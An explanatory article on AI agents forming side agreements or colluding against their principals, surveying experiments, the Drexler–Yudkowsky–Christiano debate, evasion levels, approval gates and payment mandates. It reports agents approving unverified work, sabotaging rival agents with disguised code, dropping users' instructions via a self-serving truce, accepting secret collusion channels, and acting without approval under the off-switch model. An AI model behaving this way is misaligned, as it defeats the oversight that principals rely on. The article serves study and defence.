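# Designs that keep human principals inside AI-to-AI cooperation

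## Agents, principals and agreements between machines

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act, spend money or make agreements. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Companies use agents to write software, set prices and trade, and these agents increasingly deal with other agents, some of which have different principals. They divide up work, share files and negotiate terms, often faster than a person could follow. Much of this is useful to everyone involved, but two agents can also make an agreement that serves the goals they are pursuing and leaves their principals worse off. Researchers have proposed several designs that would keep the useful cooperation and leave people in charge of its terms. It is still unclear which of these designs work once the agents are capable and have some reason to get around them.

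### Agency loss

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses economists' vocabulary for the problems of delegation. Agency loss is the gap between what a principal wants and what the agent delivers. It appears when the agent pursues a different goal and the principal cannot easily check on it. The obstacle may be hidden information, as when the seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer does not, or hidden action, as when an employee slacks off while nobody is looking.

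Their worked example is a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. Hard work gives a two-in-three chance of a find worth $2,000 and a one-in-three chance of one worth $500. Slacking reverses the odds. A miner on a fixed wage slacks, so the owner can expect $1,000. A bonus of $100, paid only for the $2,000 find, gives the miner enough reason to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. Hard work would bring in an expected $1,500 before any bonus, so the owner's loss relative to that figure falls from $500 to about $67.

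The miner's bonus works because somebody can weigh the gold. Suppose a second employee does the weighing and colludes with the miner. The owner then pays bonuses for gold that may not exist, and a larger bonus gives the two employees more reason to collude.

AI agents fit this picture fairly well. A principal rarely sees everything in an agent's context window (the text it is working from), cannot make much sense of the model's parameters, and often gets only an after-the-fact account of the agent's reasoning. Rauba and colleagues also count a supervising AI as a principal when it assigns subtasks. For human control, though, the principals who matter are the people and organisations at the top of the chain.

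### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of agent groups by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but get in each other's way. In one experiment, a driving model tuned on American rules pulled right for an emergency vehicle, while another tuned on Indian rules pulled left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untuned models. In this classification, agents with partly different goals are in conflict when at least one of them could have done better without leaving the others worse off. Overfishing a shared lake until nothing is left counts as conflict, even without violence.

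Collusion is cooperation that succeeds at the expense of others. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues, cited by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

The classification also lists seven conditions that contribute to these failures: private information, the way agents connect to one another, the pressures of training and selection, feedback loops, trouble with commitment and trust, goals or abilities that appear only in the group, and security holes. Agents that cannot rely on one another's promises fight needlessly, but they are also worse at colluding.

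Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination, but not conflict or collusion, to fade as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse, so a principal can't just wait for better models to solve them.

### Side agreements and collusion

A side agreement is an understanding between agents that their principals have not approved. It may be spoken or tacit, and many are harmless, such as when two scheduling agents settle on a common date format. Collusion is cooperation between agents at the expense of their principals or of other people.

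That line is hard to draw precisely. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses a definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, under which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. The paper's own test leaves out how the agents value their actions and depends on whether at least one outsider ends up strictly worse off. This is convenient for a principal, who can sometimes measure a loss but can seldom establish a motive. Taken alone, however, the test would also count ordinary business as collusion, since a good contract between a shop and one supplier hurts the rival supplier. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists this "boundary problem" among the open challenges. *Collusion*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation,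 uses the shorthand "undesired cooperation", which leaves open whose desires count. Here, the principals' desires come first, followed by those of other people who are harmed.

Side agreements can form without anyone proposing them. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had two agents each check a different piece of code for bugs, then approve or reject the other's checking. A rule forbade approval without the complete log of the other's work, but the logs ran to thousands of characters and messages were limited to 200, so agents could follow the rule only by rejecting. The reward usually favoured approval. Some pairs discussed the problem and agreed to accept summaries; in others, an agent relaxed the rule privately. Cahyono then told 15 colluding pairs from each of three models that the rewards had stopped. They continued to approve each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes,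 respectively. Pairs that had explicitly agreed to collude were as persistent as pairs that had not.

The rule was impossible to satisfy and the partner had usually done its checking correctly, so the principal mainly lost a safeguard against the times when it had not. When Cahyono widened the channel and planted faulty work, the colluding agents approved it in only 2 of 135 cases. The experiment is good evidence that side agreements form easily and persist after their cause is gone, but weaker evidence that they do damage.

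Collusion between agents is hard to prevent because it takes the same skills as beneficial cooperation. Two agents that want a good deal, like the members of a cartel, must work out what each side values, find terms that improve on no deal, and make their promises believable. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which set out much of the research agenda for cooperation among AI systems, acknowledges that better cooperation can harm those outside the cooperating group. It still offers the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. One argument is that cooperation by definition improves the welfare of those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a second-order effect.

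That argument is much weaker when the parties are agents. Two agents that reach an agreement each gain in whatever they are pursuing, which need not be anybody's welfare. If the agreement leaves out their principals, it may provide none of the benefit to people that the argument depends on.

There are signs that training for teamwork can spill over in this way. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that a group of its agents had coordinated through unintended channels during a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face, although the evaluation they were in was meant to test them independently. According to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subordinates of an orchestrating agent played an important role in making them defer to one another.

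Models also readily accept tools for collusion. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered players in two games a secret message channel or a secret strategic hint, and described both as unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. The two that refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often accepted when the offer was worded neutrally. Claude then took the channel every time and the hint in 49% of offers. The victims were rival players, and the prompts told the models to maximise survival and points, so the models were not betraying a principal. But the results suggest that a model's refusal can depend on the offer being labelled unfair, and side agreements between agents will not usually carry such a label.

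### A freight contract

Suppose a retailer and a carrier each hand their freight business to an agent, and the two agents agree on a series of contracts that set the price, pickup time, declared weight and penalties for late delivery. Each agent has a score, which is whatever its developer trained it to pursue or its principal told it to pursue, such as closing contracts or avoiding disputes. An agent can have a score without having its own money or any feelings about winning.

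Now suppose the agents agree to stop challenging each other. The carrier's agent stops querying loads that weigh more than declared, and the retailer's agent stops claiming penalties for late trucks. Contracts close more easily. For each contract, this side agreement adds 2 to each agent's score, but the principals lose 10 in total through worn-out trucks and empty shelves. Each principal was relying on its own agent to challenge the other one.

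If the agents' scores and people's losses are measured in the same unit, each such contract gains the agents 4 and loses people 10, for a net loss of 6. In theory, the principals could offer the agents more than 4 to forgo the contract and still lose less than 10, but they would first have to know about it.

An agent can also cheat its partner by taking the favour and not returning it. Cheating gains 3 once, and nothing from the arrangement afterwards. Whether it pays depends on the future. Let *p* be the chance, after each contract, that the same two agents will settle another. An agent that sticks to the arrangement can expect

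2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + … = 2 / (1 − *p*).

This is more than the 3 from cheating whenever *p* is greater than one third. Agents that will never meet again do better by cheating, so they have no reason to keep the side agreement. For a retailer and a carrier with a standing relationship, *p* might be 0.9. The side agreement is then worth 20 to each agent, and the principals can expect to lose 100 over its life. This calculation assumes that each agent notices when the other cheats and discounts later contracts only by the chance that they never happen, but real agents may do neither.

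### Three agents with incompatible orders

The problem with the freight agents is that they get along perfectly. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes an experiment in which agents had conflicting instructions from the start. Researchers set up three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each one to rewrite the same Python program on a fourth machine. One was told to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model and watched every run for four hours.

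With every model, the agents soon treated the others as deliberate saboteurs and began to sabotage them in turn. They disabled one another's accounts, killed competing processes and disguised hostile code as harmless. Anthropic sorted the endings into three types: force, in which one agent locked the others out; passivity, in which all but one agent refused to take any further part; and truce, in which all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down.

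With Mythos 5, the strongest model in the study, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. However, more capable models were not consistently more peaceful. Mythos-class agents often succeeded in locking out their rivals before resolving the conflict, and in some runs counted as truces, one agent first won by force and later reversed its win. Sonnet 5 came second in truces, ahead of more capable models, on the reading of the chart in a LessWrong post, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*.

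Many of the truces look like what a principal would want. The agents removed their hostile code, wrote apologies into the project's files, explained that their orders clashed, and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic does not say how many runs included such a request.

In several other runs, with Mythos 5, the agents proposed a truce in which they would build the program in each language, measure performance and keep the winner. In one of these runs, the agent told to use Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win, and that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded politely and abandoned their users' instructions.

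*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, concludes that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because a deal among the agents dropped two of the three users' requirements. That is a little unfair, since the program could move to only one language and two of the orders had to fail however the dispute ended. But the agents took away their principals' choice of which two would fail, and on what grounds. A speed test settles which version runs fastest, but nobody asked the users whether they cared more about which language the staff could maintain.

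The contest was a side agreement by the definitions above. Whether it was also collusion depends on what it is compared with. It was probably better for every principal than four hours of sabotage, but worse for at least some of them than a short message to the people in charge. Peace between agents serves their principals when the principals would have accepted its terms, and only the runs that ended with a request for a human let them decide. The absence of conflict is poor evidence that they would have accepted. A manager who watched the freight agents for signs of conflict would see quick, courteous settlements and nothing to investigate.

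The experiment shows how a clash between agents with contradictory orders can unfold, but it provides little evidence about how often such clashes begin, so the 98% should not be read as a forecast. As the commentary points out, the researchers assigned those orders themselves and gave the agents full administrator rights, and every agent was a Claude model.

### Five safeguards

Each proposed safeguard has to cope with agents that evade it out of habit, out of self-interest or by acting together. Each applies to a different part of the freight example.

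- An approval gate stops an agreement until a person accepts or refuses it, so the agents' terms would not bind before somebody at the retailer and the carrier had agreed to them.
- An inspectable channel carries the agents' messages in a form that people can read, store and understand, though sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment matched prices without exchanging any messages.
- A mediator that represents people proposes terms or acts for those who delegate to it, and brings the missing 10 back into the negotiation.
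- A reporting reward promises an agent a gain for disclosing collusion, its own or another's, and must be worth more to the agent than the future 2s it gives up.
- Random pairing draws each agent's next partner by lot, which lowers the chance of a repeat meeting and, below one third, makes cheating the better choice.

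## Whether capable agents will collude against people

All five safeguards depend on agents failing, at some point, to act as a single group. A reporting reward works only if at least one agent is willing to take it, and having one agent check another's contracts works only if the two sometimes disagree. Some researchers think that sufficiently capable AI systems will always find a way to cooperate against the people they work for. If they are right, using a second agent to check the first gives no protection. The argument began years before companies had agents to deploy, and most of it concerns systems far more capable than people.

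### Drexler's argument

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argues that people can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems, adapting the argument from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He considers oracles, AI systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own to pursue in the world. Someone who doubts an oracle's answer can ask other AI systems to check it, and the familiar objection is that the checkers would join in the deception. Drexler responds to this objection in four steps.

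1. Whether actors manage to collude depends on their circumstances. Collusion gets harder as they differ more in abilities, knowledge and roles, and it can get harder as their number grows.
2. The people who build AI systems control those circumstances, including what information reaches each system in training and in use.
3. The choices that hinder collusion are mostly choices that developers would make anyway, to get better answers.
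4. Under the right conditions collusion is a losing strategy even for a wholly selfish superintelligence, so a system that understands its situation will not attempt it.

People can therefore have untrusted AI systems check one another. Drexler lists six conditions that favour collusion and six that hinder it, and gives a practical reason for choosing each of the latter.

| Favours collusion | Hinders collusion | Practical reason to choose the hindering condition |
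|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Competing proposals improve the answers |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| Similar actors with shared histories and goals | Diverse actors, some with opposed goals | Proposing and criticising are different jobs |
| Any pair can communicate freely | Information flows through a few limited channels | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
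| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions and little visibility | A fixed model with no memory of past problems gives stable results |
| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Actors do not share that knowledge | Each system needs only the information relevant to its task |

Drexler argues against the claim that advanced AI systems will collude however people arrange them. To refute it, he needs only some arrangements in which they do not collude. Describing a pair of models that would collude does not answer him, because he never said that every arrangement was safe. This makes his position easy to defend but less useful to a retailer whose agent already deals with one carrier's agent every day, because the retailer needs to know whether its own arrangement is safe.

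### Yudkowsky's reply

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He thinks the 20 would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. If all of them do better by cooperating than by working against each other, a designer who relies on them to stay divided is assuming they will miss every way to reach a deal. They are much better than the designer at finding such ways, including ones the designer never thought of.

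AI systems might collude by reasoning about each other's code. In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs a nanotechnological system and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI checks the design and secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a good reason to approve.

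*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* prompted an analogy in which the leader of a poor country tries to play two rival industrial nations against each other. The rivals understand one another far better than the leader understands either, and they outmanoeuvre him. The analogy shows why the scheme feels naive, but it leaves out Drexler's second step, because the leader did not build the two nations or decide what each would know.

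More specific doubts concern whether agents could collude by inspecting each other's code. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) points out that an AI's values may not fit into an explicit formula that two systems could merge, and that each system may be unsure whether the other is lying about its code. It is also unclear why two companies would let their agents inspect each other, though each company has good reason to inspect its own. Yudkowsky himself says that verifying such a commitment is beyond human-level intelligence. His argument concerns agents above some level of ability, so it gives little guidance about less capable ones.

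Drexler writes in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, that his case does not assume AI systems' intelligence must be limited. A superintelligent oracle would work out that other systems exist, but also that many of them are unlike itself and have the job of exposing it. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can close off enough routes to collusion, and neither side has a proof.

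### Christiano and the unstated assumptions

Paul Christiano doubts that collusion is inevitable, but *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) describes how it might arise. He imagines two agents that each get a daily chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent interferes, it gains 1 and the thief loses 2. Each agent gains by stopping the other, so it seems that neither will ever steal.

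But if the agents can make binding promises, each can promise to interfere only if the other does, and both will steal every day. If the designer rules out such promises, the prospect of retaliation the next day can produce the same result. If the designer lets the agents meet only once, they may still coordinate by seeing each other's reasoning, knowing how the other thinks, or simulating the other. Christiano is unsure whether there are other ways they could collude.

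He still concludes that the case for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions" and that nobody had written it out in a form he could assess. He looks most closely at the assumption that training produces systems willing to lose a little now to influence what others do later. He argues that ordinary training by gradient descent doesn't do this. It adjusts the system in small steps, towards versions that would have scored better in the situation the system actually faced. A version that stops the thief scores 1 and a version that looks away scores 0, so training favours stopping the thief, regardless of how this affects later relations.

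Christiano limits his reassurance to systems trained on immediate objectives. If people combine several agents with conflicting long-term goals, he says, they should expect no better than some compromise among those goals. That exception applies much more widely now than it did in 2015. Developers train agents on tasks with many steps, and *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard method that gives the whole run a single score. Training can therefore reward an early favour to another agent that helps raise the score ten steps later.

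### Copies that decide alike

Drexler's conditions make it risky for an agent to trust its partner. An agent dealing with a copy of itself may not face that risk, because it can expect the copy to make the same choice about whether to keep a side agreement or cheat.

In the freight example, cheating brings an agent 3, but only if its partner keeps the arrangement. Suppose that both get nothing when both cheat. Let *b* be the chance that the partner makes whatever choice the agent makes, and suppose that otherwise the partner keeps the arrangement. Cheating is then worth 3(1 − *b*) on average, and keeping the arrangement is worth 2. Keeping it is therefore better whenever *b* is greater than one third, even if the two agents will never meet again.

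Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Under causal decision theory, it ignores this correlation and cheats unless its choice causes the other agent's. A principal's main concern is which theory the agents follow.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each model was told how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of the time when similarity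 was 80%, and it never cooperated above that similarity. Each figure rests on only 10 samples. The game also had no victim, so it tested cooperation, not collusion. But the models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and said little about both players' welfare, and an agent could apply the same reasoning to a side agreement. Kundu and colleagues also cite an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which greater capability was associated with more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory.

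Cooperation fell when the game had more than two players. A formal model of such reasoning by Kundu and colleagues may explain why. In a symmetric game with *n* equally similar players, a stable outcome in the model falls short of the best shared outcome by at most a fraction 1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹ of the range of payoffs. When *b* is 0.9, this limit is 10% for two players and about 86% for twenty, which guarantees almost nothing. For exact copies, *b* is 1 and the shortfall is zero however many players there are. On this model, adding agents can therefore make collusion harder among agents that are merely similar, but not among exact copies.

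Drexler accepts that copies might collude, and he advises counting any number of them as one source of information. Designers can still restrict what copies tell each other and deny them a shared clock, so that they cannot coordinate the timing of their actions. They can also rerun a copy from a saved state to see what it does when circumstances change. His main answer, though, is to avoid giving copies of the same model conflicting jobs, such as designing something and testing it.

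### Large groups and pairs

A middle view between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's accepts that a large, diverse and carefully designed group of systems can resist collusion. But it expects that two very capable systems in an open-ended contest would almost certainly collude, which is relevant to the freight example because it involves two agents.

Experiments with current models give this view some support. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents set prices in a repeated market without telling them to collude. Two agents instructed to care about long-run profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one agent cared only about short-run profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. With three agents that cared about long-run profit, prices rose to 36% above the competitive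 level, but the figure was 11% with four and 3% with five.

Adding more agents eventually hindered collusion, but going from two to three made it worse. The kind of diversity mattered too. Pairing a large model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Pairing a language model with Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method, reduced this to between 2% and 8%.

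One model's refusal can also be enough to prevent collusion. In the games that Zeng and Rudzicz studied, GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a secret strategic hint, but only 3% of those offers led to an alliance. It chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude turned down every invitation. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually chose GPT-4.1, and 97% of its offers ended in an alliance. Claude's refusals protected the other players only because models seeking a partner chose it, which the game did not require.

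### The conditions as agents are deployed now

Drexler's second step assumes that one designer controls the circumstances of all the systems involved. That is roughly true inside one company, but the retailer controls only its own agent, not the carrier's model, memory or instructions. When agents have different principals, nobody can impose the conditions that hinder collusion on the whole group, and several of the conditions that favour it arise without anyone choosing them.

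Kundu and colleagues observe that users tend to pick from a handful of the most capable models, so agents that meet often run on models from the same family. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agents in use, found that developers had released most of them in 2024 and 2025 on top of older models.

Models from rival laboratories learn from overlapping text, and researchers have found that they make similar errors. The shared text includes textbooks on cartels and game theory, so it is hard to keep agents from learning what conditions make collusion work.

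Limited channels are practical for a set of oracles in one data centre but much harder to maintain for agents whose job is to use the internet. In the Hugging Face incident, they failed even inside an evaluation.

An agent on a long-running task, such as managing freight for a year, has to remember what happened last month. In the code-checking experiment described earlier, Cahyono found that erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case. Erasing only one part, such as past messages, failed to end it in eight of nine combinations of model and memory type. Drexler's memoryless systems would have been safe from this kind of collusion, but a company that erases its agents' memories loses much of their usefulness.

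Cahyono also replaced one colluder with a fresh agent running on a different model. When agents were still rewarded for approving unverified work, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Using different models therefore offers little protection if every agent faces the same incentive.

A principal can still create some of the hindering conditions by giving agents opposed roles, adding independent reviewers and restricting messages within its own systems. Agents that want to collude may also be bad at it. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, notes that a coalition can fail because it coordinates badly or cannot carry out the actions it needs. But an ordinary contract negotiation between two companies' agents has most of the features in Drexler's left-hand column, so his argument gives little assurance against collusion in such a negotiation as it stands.

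### Three levels of evasion

Whether agents will collude is too broad a question for judging a particular safeguard, because an agent that has slipped into a bad habit calls for different measures from one that weighs its chances of being caught. It helps to separate evasion into three levels, based on what the agents are trying to do.

In **unintended evasion**, agents get around a safeguard through habit, pressure or imitation, without intending to. Suppose the carrier's agent loses points each time a query about an overweight load delays a contract, and the retailer's agent loses points for disputes. After a few months, the carrier's agent raises fewer queries and the retailer's agent has stopped claiming penalties for late trucks, though nobody proposed a deal.

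Luo and colleagues show how strong such pressure can be, using a version of Cahyono's checking task in which the log required by the rule is again too long to send. A correct verdict earns 10 points. If the partner's work is right with probability *p*, approving it blindly earns 10*p* on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). The partner was right about 87% of the time, so breaking the rule earned an average of 8.7 points and following it 1.3. The gap widens as agents get better at their work. Qwen3.6-27B never colluded in the first episode, but over ten episodes both agents approved without the log 65% of the time. Training that rewarded verdicts for the evidence behind them cut this to 1%. The training worked well against a bad habit, but the experiment did not test agents that were set on getting around the rule.

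In **self-interested evasion**, each agent wants to get around the safeguard but would betray its partner for a better offer. The freight agents now understand that their arrangement is worth 20 to each, and they keep it out of their reports. If the retailer offered the carrier's agent 25 to reveal it, and the agent believed the offer, it would accept. Keppo and colleagues' pricing agents behaved somewhat like this, cooperating less when one of them had less to gain from the future.

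In **united evasion**, the agents share a goal or are copies that decide alike, and no offer turns one against the other. Both freight agents might run on the same model and have the goal of getting contracts through without human involvement. The carrier's agent will then refuse the retailer's offer, whether it is 25 or 2,500, because it is pursuing the shared goal and expects its counterpart to refuse too. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences with different goals to become just as hard to turn against each other, by committing themselves to a deal that each can verify. The evidence for united evasion among today's agents is thin, and Kundu and colleagues' results are more a reason to take it seriously than a demonstration of it.

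A safeguard *survives* a level if the premises of the argument for it remain true when agents evade it in that way. Suppose the carrier installs a scale at its depot that sends each truck's weight straight to a manager. The argument for the scale rests on two premises, that the agents cannot change the reading and that the manager looks at it. Neither depends on the agents distrusting each other, so the scale survives all three levels. If another copy of the same agent runs the scale, the first premise fails under united evasion. It could also fail at a lower level if a more capable agent learned to alter the reading, so each premise has to be checked against what agents can do as well as what they want.

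A safeguard that works at a higher level may still fail at a lower one. Penalties are meant for agents that weigh gains and losses, and agents acting out of habit may hardly respond to them. When Cahyono deducted 10 points from colluding agents, without explanation, for every approval without the full log, the three models still colluded in 66%, 100% and 98% of episodes. A message that named the violation lowered the first model's rate to 19%, but the other two stayed above 80%.

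## Agreements that bind only after a person approves

With an approval gate, the retailer's agent and the carrier's agent can still negotiate as fast as they like, but they produce only a draft. Their agreement is a commitment conditional on approval, so neither company owes the other anything until someone with the authority to do so accepts those particular terms.

Two other arrangements are easy to confuse with this one. Under advance authority, a person approves limits, such as any load under $1,200 with a carrier on a list, and the agent can then bind the company to any deal within them, even if nobody has seen its terms. Under ratification, the agent agrees first and the principal decides afterwards whether to adopt the deal. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the standard American definition of ratification, "the affirmance of a prior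 act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had had authority from the start.

A manager who approves a contract after it is made has worse options than one who approves it beforehand, because her goods may already be on the way to the warehouse by the time she reads it.

### Who refuses an unsigned agreement

An instruction telling an agent to ask first works only if the agent is willing to follow it. An approval gate is enforced from outside the agent, by a counterparty, court or payment system that treats the unsigned draft as void.

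A court would probably start from agency law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. An AI agent is not a legal person, so lawyers can apply agency law to it only by extension, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) sets out to do.

Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority*, a commentary on principles of international commercial law, gives the basic rule. When an agent exceeds its authority, its acts do not bind the principal and the third party to each other. The exception is apparent authority, which arises when the principal has let the agent look authorised. If the retailer's agent has closed a hundred contracts alone and the retailer has honoured them all, the carrier can reasonably assume that the agent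 may close the next one alone too. An approval gate that the carrier has never heard of may not stop that contract from binding the retailer.

American statutes on electronic contracts also tend to bind the principal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, as allowing two agents to form a contract with no human review. The law firm Baker McKenzie quotes the federal E-SIGN Act, under which nobody can deny a contract legal effect "solely" because software formed it. A contract can therefore still be challenged on other grounds, including that the agent had no authority. But a retailer that says nothing about approval will probably have to honour its agent's agreements. If it wants a person to approve contracts before they bind, it should tell its counterparties in advance, for example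 in a master agreement under which no freight contract exists until a named person at each company has signed it.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes another provision of the same model law, section 10(2), which lets customers reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error. This gives the companies that provide agents a good reason to add a review step. But a customer who had the chance to correct an error and let it pass has arguably adopted the transaction. A review screen that people click through may therefore protect the provider more than the customer.

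### Signed payment mandates

A payment system can refuse an unsigned agreement automatically. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification contributed by Google for purchases by AI agents, works like this when the user is present:

1. The shopping agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs a record of it.
2. The agent sends the order to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run without a language model. The user sees the final terms there and signs two mandates, one for the merchant and one for the payment side.
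3. Each mandate contains a hash of the order, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the order.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate before it releases a payment credential.
5. The merchant checks its own mandate against the order before completing the sale.

If the agent changes the order after the user has signed, the hashes no longer match and the sale should fail. All these checks must run in deterministic code because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker.

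AP2 also has a mode for users who are absent. The user gives authority in advance by signing "open" mandates that contain only constraints, such as a budget. The agent later fills in a specific order and signs it with its own key. The merchant can check that the order fits the constraints, but no person has approved the order. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, says payments by agents break the assumption that the user is present when a payment is authorised. Much of the industry's work therefore aims to make advance authority verifiable, which is useful but gives people less control than an approval gate.

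The standards are still new. Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard contributed a related framework called Verifiable Intent, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, is also working on a way for banks and merchants to look up what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

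American Express published its own framework on 13 October 2026. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the framework had no live integrations yet, and that the company's planned protection against agents' errors may not cover subjective instructions such as "best".

Most of this work is for shoppers. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* mentions business procurement as another intended use, which would include freight. But AP2's scope excludes delegation from one shopping agent to another. A payment mandate also doesn't stop an agent from quietly failing to claim a penalty.

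### How a required signature can help a negotiator

An approval gate can strengthen an agent's bargaining position, although a counterparty may prefer to deal with someone who can close a deal without one. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and each then needs ratification at home. A negotiator's win-set is the set of agreements that the people at home would accept. A smaller win-set makes a deal less likely, but it can improve the terms the negotiator gets if a deal is reached. During the talks over the Panama Canal, American officials warned the Panamanians that a treaty had to satisfy 67 senators.

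Suppose the carrier's agent would accept anything above $900 to haul a load, and the retailer's agent may pay up to $1,200. If they split the difference, they settle on $1,050. Now suppose the retailer's manager has to sign, and the carrier's agent knows that she refuses anything above $1,000. Splitting the difference now gives $950. If she refused anything above $850, there would be no deal.

For this to work, the carrier's agent has to believe the manager's limit is real, and the retailer's agent has to want a low price. Putnam starts from a negotiator who only wants a deal that the people at home will accept, though he recognises that real negotiators have their own motives. If both freight agents mostly want to close contracts, they may bring the manager a price of $1,000 every time, because she will sign it and neither agent has to haggle. She can refuse, but she never sees the $950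 contract they could have negotiated. If she understands the terms, she can reject any deal that would leave her company worse off than no deal, but her approval doesn't ensure that the deal is a good one.

### The off-switch game

So far, other parties have had to enforce the approval gate, but an agent might also wait for approval because waiting serves its own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The agent can act at once, propose the action and wait for the human's answer, or switch itself off.

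Suppose the retailer's agent finds a contract but cannot tell how much the manager minds late deliveries. It estimates a 60% chance that the contract is worth $1,000 to the retailer and a 40% chance that it costs the retailer $1,000. Signing without approval is worth $200 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the agent waits for approval, a manager who knows her preferences will approve a good contract and refuse a bad one, so waiting is worth $600 on average.

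When the human never makes a mistake, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. Real people do make mistakes, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. In their model of a fallible human, the chance that she approves an action worth *U* is

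1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)),

where *β* measures her irrationality. As *β* approaches zero she stops making mistakes, and when it is very large she might as well toss a coin. She approves an action worth exactly *β* about 73% of the time.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved an exact threshold for this model. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the agent waits when

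|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*).

The agent acts if the mean lies above this range and switches itself off if the mean lies below it. A confident enough agent regards a refusal as more likely to be the human's mistake than its own.

If the agent expects a contract to be worth $400 to the retailer, with a standard deviation of $300, and *β* is $100, it waits for the manager's approval because the threshold is 90,000 / 200 = $450. If the manager is more erratic and *β* is $200, the threshold falls to $225 and the agent signs without her approval.

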